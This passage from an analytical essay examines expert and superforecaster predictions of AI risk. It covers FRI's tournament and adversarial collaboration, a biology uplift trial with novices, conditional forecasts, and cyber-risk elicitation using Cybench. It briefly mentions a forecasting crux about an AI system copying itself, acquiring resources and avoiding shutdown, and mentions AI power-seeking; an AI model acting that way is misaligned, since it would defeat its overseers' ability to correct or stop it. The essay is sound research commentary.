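Only about 30 AI experts answered, so their medians are much less certain than the superforecasters'.

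Many of the teams' arguments were about whether AI could kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little by killing them. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. But this dispute can't explain much of the gap between the groups. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%, so the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

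Some participants expected advanced AI much later than others, which could also explain their different forecasts for 2100. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI in the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. Even under the same assumption about AGI, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'.

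Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk. However, the follow-up question, as she quotes it, asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields. The apparent increase may therefore come largely from the change in wording.

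The groups disagreed less about what to do. When FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why so few minds changed

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, who would treat informed people's considered opinions as evidence. Each group needed to change its odds of extinction by 2100 by a factor of less than three to agree on a middle figure of about 1.1%.

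Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

The pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people. Someone who believes this would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The participants' overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence of bias, because FRI could check them against those people's actual answers.

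Participants who commented on FRI's announcement mostly blamed the format. One doubted that such complex disagreements could be settled in written comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. The same participant reported feeling no connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

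The experts who took part were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern that AI could cause human extinction is common in the effective altruism movement, so many of the experts may have arrived with settled views.

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussing them among a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

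FRI also looked at the forecasters who were best at predicting everyone else's answers. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. If predicting other people's forecasts is a sign of good judgment, this supports the lower estimates. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting one another, possibly just because they belong to a small community and have often discussed forecasts together.

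### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller project that avoided several of these problems. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

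Over eight weeks, each participant spent 25 to 100 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. They considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe | Start | End |
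|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group accounted for nearly all the change in percentage points, but the two groups changed their odds by similar amounts. The concerned group's odds fell by a factor of 1.33, and the sceptical group's rose by a factor of 1.20. At the end, the concerned group's odds were still 208 times the sceptical group's, down from 333 times at the start.

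Even this small convergence may not have come from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. FRI had no control group, so it couldn't measure how much the estimates would have changed without the discussion. People chosen because they disagree strongly may also give less extreme estimates when they answer again.

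The collaboration is good evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for people like the participants. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they understood what they were rejecting.

Disputes in other fields often end similarly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

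### What a crux is worth

FRI also asked the participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main question. It wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so the groups would not have to wait until 2100 to learn something.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the present one:

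0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This has to hold for anyone with coherent beliefs. A person who expected their estimate to fall on average should already have lowered it.

The value of a crux to a participant depends on how far each possible answer would move their estimate. The logarithmic score can measure this value. At 25%, the participant expects a penalty of 0.562 for the forecast of catastrophe, or 0.533 if they learn the answer to the crux first. Learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe would reduce the penalty to zero, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as knowing the outcome. For at least half of the participants in each group, FRI found a question worth at least 5–10% as much.

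But a question can be informative for both sides without bringing them closer together. FRI therefore also measured how much the answer would change the gap between two people, on average over the possible answers. Suppose two people disagree about whether testers will find a dangerous capability in an AI system by 2030:

| | Chance that testers find it | Risk estimate if they do | Risk estimate if they don't | Risk estimate now |
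|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 50% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

They are now 24 points apart. The gap would widen to 27 points if testers found the capability, because the concerned person's estimate would rise further than the sceptic's. It would narrow to 19.5 points if they didn't. Using 35%, the average of the two people's probabilities, the expected gap is

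0.35 × 27 + 0.65 × 19.5 ≈ 22.1

so the crux would close about 1.9 points, or 8% of the disagreement.

If the two people instead agreed on how likely the discovery was, the expected gap would stay at exactly 24 points, however strongly they would react. Each person's current estimate is already a weighted average of what they would believe after each answer, so the current gap is the same average of the two possible gaps. The only exception is a crux that could leave the sceptic more worried than the concerned person. A crux can therefore usually be expected to bring people closer together only if they disagree about it now. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term AI developments, so there was little disagreement that a question about 2030 could settle.

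FRI's best crux was whether METR, the evaluation organisation behind the trial with software developers, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one concerned and one sceptical participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to an expected 21.48, a drop of about 1.2 points, or 5% of their disagreement. This is an average, so the actual gap may narrow by more or even widen when the question resolves.

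Participants could not close the rest of the gap by adding up the effects of several cruxes. If AI can copy itself, it can probably also do other worrying things, so participants would learn less from the second answer than from the first. FRI did not measure how the cruxes were related. For a later project, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions, and collected 75.

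The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes.

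### What the two groups expected

Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

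The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population through misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. This list is broader than existential catastrophe, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement. When FRI kept the 2100 deadline but asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

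Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement reflects deeper habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans on most continents, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. Both are reference classes, as the Good Judgment Project's training uses the term, but forecasters can't learn from that training which one to use for something unprecedented.

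The most informative cruxes for each group included whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be reasonable if respected colleagues change their minds only after learning something important. It may also mean that people adjust their views to fit their social circle.

### What the tournament's early results show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI published a check of their accuracy that September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results in AI:

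| Test on which AI reached the result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If they instead reflect a single surprise about the general pace of AI, the average probabilities the groups gave them (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters) favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

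The climate questions suggest another reason for caution, because experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology but were closer to the truth only in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't, or experts may tend to expect quick progress in their own fields and have been lucky with AI.

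Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the rule of predicting no change or the rule of extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

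FRI also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to prefer the sceptics' forecasts or the worriers'.

This falls short of evidence that no connection exists. The score was based on 38 questions, some closely related, so it is a rough measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller. It also combined questions about AI with questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices, and a person may be good at forecasting one but not the other.

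Even a perfect measure of skill at forecasting benchmarks might not settle the dispute about AI risk by 2100, because benchmark results are evidence about how soon AI will become powerful. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Rapid progress should worry them somewhat, since they expected AI to take centuries to displace humans, but it doesn't show that a powerful AI would want to kill people or be able to.

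Forecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that later forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the results. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

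### A talk at Harvard

FRI's participants mostly kept their views after months of argument, but an audience at Harvard changed theirs noticeably in about an hour. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed this audience in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

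Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if its development went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as "40–60%". Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of about 180 attendees. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

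| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The groups started with similar estimates, so room to rise doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. Bayesians with less certain priors would also move more, but newcomers may also find it harder to spot a weak argument, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The fall among the experts came from only two people changing their answers.

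People who changed their estimates became more confident, and Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that these people were updating their beliefs. A misleading but persuasive talk would probably also make people more confident.

Without a control group, the surveys can't show how much of the increase came from the arguments. Some of it may have come from anchoring or the wish to please, although responses were anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second survey, the matched sample would exaggerate the talk's effect.

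The audience was also far from typical. People who go to a talk about a book with that title are probably already interested in the subject, and their median before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers typed in their own numbers, while the audience chose from a list of ranges and had to assume unimpeded development. That list would also have hidden most of the disagreement in FRI's tournament, because its lowest option, "under 5%", includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

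Measured in odds, the Harvard audience's forecasts shifted about as much as those of each group in FRI's adversarial collaboration. The rise from 50.5% to 56.9% increased the odds by a factor of about 1.3. The Harvard audience mostly moved in one direction, so the change is clear in the average. FRI's two groups moved towards each other, but they had started so far apart that this made little difference to the gap between them.

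The organisers of a similar talk could create a control group by holding it twice and randomly assigning half of those who sign up to the first date and half to the second. Everyone would answer the survey before the first talk, just after it, and again a few weeks later, before the second talk.

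## Telling forecasters the result of an AI biology trial

The Harvard audience heard arguments but saw no new data. In a 2025 study, FRI asked forecasters to predict the result of an experiment on AI and biology. It also asked them about the risk of a disease outbreak, before and after they learned the result.

A common worry is that language models might help untrained people make a dangerous virus, since the models do better than experts on many written tests of biology. But someone can know how a procedure works and still fail at it in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to measure how much the models help in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

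The trial's 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. Everyone had internet access and low-risk materials but no instructions on methods. A random half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks resembling steps in building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

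### Forecasts of the result

Before the trial's result was available, FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when they chose the trial's size.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
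|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

The evidence that superforecasters were better than the experts is weak. When Parry and colleagues compared them with all the experts together, the p-values were 0.727 for the forecasts without AI and 0.239 for those with it. The virologists differed more clearly from everyone else, but the p-values were still 0.179 and 0.065. When Parry and colleagues redrew the sample at random many times, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the redraws, so that order is probably right.

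Everyone also forecast the same trial, and its low success rates happened to favor the superforecasters, who gave lower forecasts than experts, as they had on many questions in FRI's tournament.

The virologists were the least accurate about how often novices would succeed, but not necessarily about how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. Dividing one group median by another gives only a rough guide to what individuals expected. In a later analysis that combined all five of the trial's tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both groups' ratios and the possibility of no effect.

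The forecasts may have been too high partly because people had to complete all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances for each one, so errors multiply. A forecaster who overestimates each chance by a quarter will overestimate the product by a factor of almost two. The trial's designers had run pilot tests, but they still made a bigger error than the typical forecaster.

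The result showed that the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but it was only weak evidence against their forecast that AI would roughly double a novice's chances. If 27% of novices could have succeeded with AI, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 implied by the whole panel's medians. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

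### The outbreak forecast before and after

In the same survey, FRI asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. The median forecast was 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

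If the trial's result caused the whole change, the implied likelihood ratio is the new odds divided by the old:

(0.002 / 0.998) / (0.003 / 0.997) ≈ 0.67

A Bayesian would make this change if the result was two-thirds as likely in a world that will have such an outbreak in 2028 as in one that won't.

However, this ratio comes from group medians, and the forecaster who gave the median answer the first time may not have given it the second time. If we instead calculated a ratio for each of the 65 people, 26 would be below 1 and 30 would be exactly 1. The median ratio would therefore be 1, meaning the typical forecaster did not update.

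The medians also depend on who is included. The main text of Parry and colleagues' report gives a first-survey median of 0.3% for the full sample, but a footnote implies it was 0.3% for the 65 who returned and 0.2% for all 77. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changed the median as much as the trial's result did.

A small change in the forecasts would have been reasonable, because the trial provides no direct evidence about laboratory accidents or attacks by trained scientists, which also count towards the outbreak risk. A forecaster who attributed a third of the 0.3% to novices using AI would have to conclude from the trial that this part of the risk was zero to reach 0.2%.

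The forecasters reacted far more strongly on the question that the trial addressed directly. Their median forecast for success with AI had been 27%, but after seeing the result they expected only 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If they had originally expected the 2026 models to help at least as much as those of 2025, their update weight was at least

(27 − 7) / (27 − 5.2) ≈ 0.92

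which is more than twice the weights that Haaland and colleagues cite for professional economic forecasts. So there is little sign here of the resistance to null results that Ahrenshop and colleagues reported. Some of this could be anchoring, since the middle half of the new forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, just above the 5.2% that the forecasters had been shown.

### Three possible causes

A METR (2026) post by a researcher who worked on the trial attributes the lower risk estimates to the surprising result. But the forecasters also saw one another's answers, and three months of other news had passed. FRI had no control group, so it can't tell how much each of these affected the estimates.

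If people were equally likely to move up or down, independently of one another, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would happen only about 0.6% of the time. Seeing other people's forecasts would tend to pull high estimates down and low ones up, so it probably can't explain the whole imbalance. It more naturally explains another of FRI's findings, that forecasts of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. Losing 12 forecasters could also have narrowed the range if their views were unusual.

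The most accurate forecasters' responses also cast doubt on surprise as the main cause. FRI scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the 15 most accurate people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Six of these 15 lowered their outbreak forecast, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. The most accurate forecasters' median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a slightly larger change in odds than the whole panel's. The result presumably surprised them less than it surprised the others, so if surprise were the main cause, a smaller share of them should have changed their minds. With only 15 people, this is weak evidence that something other than surprise moved many of the forecasters.

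To separate the causes, FRI could have randomly divided the returning forecasters into four groups and shown them the result, the other forecasts, both or neither. That would have left about 16 people in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Questioning everyone in stages would work better with a panel this small. Forecasters could first give a new estimate before seeing anything, which would capture the effect of three months of news. They could then answer again after seeing the result, and a third time after seeing the other forecasts. Some people would stick to their earlier answers to look consistent, but FRI would at least know when each change happened.

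Outcomes won't show whether the update improved the forecasts. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, that will favour a forecast of 0.2% over one of 0.3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.001 to 1.

### Updates stated in advance

Trials like this one are slow and expensive. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million and says four people had to focus on it for over a year. Researchers can learn something about how experts would react to a trial without running it by asking for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities experts give assuming a particular event or result.

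For a Bayesian, a conditional forecast is an update stated in advance. If a forecaster says today that the chance of an outbreak would be 0.7% given a certain result, and later learns that result and nothing else relevant, the new forecast should be 0.7%. Governments could use such forecasts to decide beforehand which results would justify new safety rules. Recording the forecasts also makes it harder for people to claim later that an unwelcome result was irrelevant.

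FRI asked its panel to imagine that Active Site had repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Assumed result of the repeat | Median chance of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% succeed | 0.3% |
| 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed | 1.3% |

A fivefold improvement with AI would therefore multiply the odds of an outbreak by about 2.3 compared with the first row. The risk rises less than the success rate, as we would expect if much of the risk comes from accidents and trained people.

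As with FRI's cruxes, these answers must average to the forecaster's present estimate when weighted by the probability of each result. Someone who gives the first two answers in the table, and thinks there is a 10% chance of the fivefold improvement and a 90% chance of none, should now forecast 0.34%. The panel thought large improvements were unlikely. Even for a repeat in 2030, its median forecast for success with AI was only 11%. The rows for large improvements therefore add little to the panel's present estimate of the risk, but they would matter a lot if the panel had again misjudged what AI can do.

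The question format may affect these answers too. A forecaster asked for the risk at 5%, 25% and 50% success can easily see that the researcher expects the estimates to rise. FRI could check this by showing each forecaster only one of the three results.

### A capability that arrived early

In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a hypothetical condition soon came true. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the condition that, by early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about five.

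Most survey participants thought AI wouldn't match the best team on the test until after 2030. But when FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey.

These experts underestimated AI on a written test, whereas the forecasters in the later study overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Assuming that test scores and practical help rise together could explain both mistakes. Someone who thinks AI could help novices build a virus once it can answer virologists' questions would be surprised that it passes the test so soon and that novices still get little help from it.

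If the experts had reacted to the news about o3 as their conditional forecasts implied, their estimates would have risen to about 1.5%. FRI doesn't report asking them again. However, the panel that forecast Active Site's trial still gave a median of 0.3% when it answered after August 2025, months after o3 had reached the threshold. That panel included biosecurity experts and superforecasters, and its question covered the same year and a slightly wider range of outbreaks.

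This comparison is rough, because the later panel may have contained different people and some of them may not have known about o3's score. But it suggests that the stated fivefold increase never happened. Experts who imagined AI matching the best virologists on a test may have pictured a system that was as capable as a virologist in other ways too. When a model passed the test without those other abilities, they may have concluded that the test mattered less than they had thought. That could be a sensible correction or an excuse for not changing their minds, and we can't tell which from the medians.

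The experts' answers to another question in the study also suggest that they weren't reacting only to the condition as written. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a test. We would expect the first condition to be far more alarming, since it describes dangerous help itself, while the test measures only an ability that might lead to it. The gap is small and could be noise, but even equal medians would be surprising.

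FRI also asked how safeguards would change the 1.25%. The median forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and if major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline.

Governments that pass laws requiring these safeguards are probably taking other precautions against biological attacks too, and a forecast conditional on the laws reflects those precautions as well. A forecaster could therefore give a low figure without thinking the laws themselves would do much. To measure the effect of the laws, researchers should ask forecasters to imagine two worlds that are alike except for the safeguards.

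### What would follow from automated AI research

Conditional forecasts can also show whether two groups disagree about how to interpret evidence or only about how worried to be before seeing it. METR and FRI tried this in a pilot survey on the automation of AI research, with eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters.

The main question was about "effective compute", a measure of progress that combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If developers use twice as much computing power, and new algorithms halve the amount needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance of a "threefold acceleration" before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

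| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that finding out whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But the table shows this only for the case where AI succeeds. Suppose both groups think there is a 20% chance of that. To be consistent, their forecasts if AI fails would have to be about 19.9% for the experts and 5.5% for the superforecasters. The gap would then widen from 12 points to 14.4, and the average gap across both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, would still be 12. The average gap stays the same for any crux to which both sides assign the same probability.

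The experts' change from 20% to 20.5% is also ambiguous. They may have thought that success on month-long projects would reveal little about acceleration, or they may have been almost sure that AI would succeed, so assuming it did changed little. Participants said that a different condition, a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, hardly changed their forecasts because many of them already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. Researchers who ask for a conditional forecast should therefore also ask how likely the condition is.

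The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was over 18% and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions when they assumed an acceleration. They seemed to agree roughly on the strength of the evidence but started from very different levels of concern, so the same news would leave them almost as far apart as before.

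The two groups may not have been imagining the same thing, as that reading assumes they were. The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration would mean AI had become as capable as people in all areas, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR also warns that some of the medians are fragile, because individual answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. With 18 participants, replacing two or three of them could have changed the results considerably.

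### Whether people update as they said they would

Using conditional forecasts as planned updates works only if people react to a real result as they said they would. To test this, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) compared, in *Updating*, the probability people gave to an event while supposing that something else was true with the probability people gave after learning that it was true. In three experiments the two probabilities differed substantially, and supposing had less effect than learning.

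If the same is true of experts on biological risk, FRI's table understates how much they would react to a repeat of the trial. One comparison from FRI's study fits this. When forecasters supposed that a repeat in 2026 would find about 5% success, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. After they learned that the 2025 trial had found this, the median was 0.2%. A second low success rate, with better models, should if anything be more reassuring than the first. But the people who learned the real result had also seen one another's forecasts, so this is weak evidence. The comparison between FRI's two panels suggests the opposite. Experts said that AI's success on the virology test would raise the risk fivefold, but the later median showed no rise.

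People can also have good reasons to depart from a stated update. A conditional question describes a result in one sentence, but a real trial provides much more information. Active Site's forecasters could learn that the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, or that both groups of novices found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that the trial's results may not accurately estimate the worst-case risk, partly because people will become better at using the models. A forecaster who weighs all this could give a probability far from the one they gave for "5% succeed" without being inconsistent.

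To find out whether stated updates can be trusted, researchers need to compare each person's conditional forecast with their forecast after learning the result. If Active Site repeats its trial, FRI could ask the same forecasters for conditional forecasts shortly before publication, show them only the main result, and immediately ask again. It could also tell a random half of the panel the real result and ask the other half to suppose it. Both groups would consider the same number on the same day, so a difference between their forecasts beyond chance would show how much the effect of learning a result differs from that of imagining it.

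## From benchmark results to estimates of cyber risk

In its biology studies, FRI asked experts what a test score or a trial result implied about the risk of an outbreak. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has asked similar questions about cybercrime. AI developers routinely test whether their systems can solve security puzzles, but scores on these benchmarks do not show how many more attacks will succeed. SaferAI has used expert judgment to estimate that number.

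### A two-hour pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's pilot, which covered one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already gained access create and install malicious software. In another study, professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The pilot's experts estimated the chance of success if the criminals had unrestricted use of an AI system, based on the hardest puzzle that the system could solve.

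The puzzles came from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from security contests. The fastest human team's time on each task serves as a measure of its difficulty. The researchers chose five tasks, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and give an estimate, five minutes to see and discuss one another's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise.

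SaferAI invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted and nine attended. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, and two others left after the first hour, so the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from five people. One of the listed participants also co-wrote the paper.

The experts worked in two groups, and the researchers put people from the same organisation in different groups. These averages are calculated from the published individual estimates:

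| Human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that contest puzzles are isolated problems while real attacks are messy, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

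Murray and colleagues conclude that an AI that had mastered Cybench would raise the chance of success to between 40% and 65%. Yet none of the five experts gave a final answer in that range for the hardest task. Three said 70% or 75%, and two said 38%. The published range seems to come from a curve fitted to the averages of the experts' answers.

The researchers also estimate that the AI systems of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, but that figure is now out of date. The estimates for harder tasks should last longer, because they are conditional forecasts about any AI that reaches the stated level. However, the experts on biological risk also made a conditional forecast, that a high test score would greatly increase the danger, and later forecasts showed no such increase after an AI achieved the score.

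Murray and colleagues acknowledge several faults in the pilot. The sample was small and time was short. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each one. The experts didn't know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, or whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once, and they made different assumptions. A task can also take people a long time because it is tedious, in which case solving it is weak evidence of an AI's skill.

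### What agreement within a panel means

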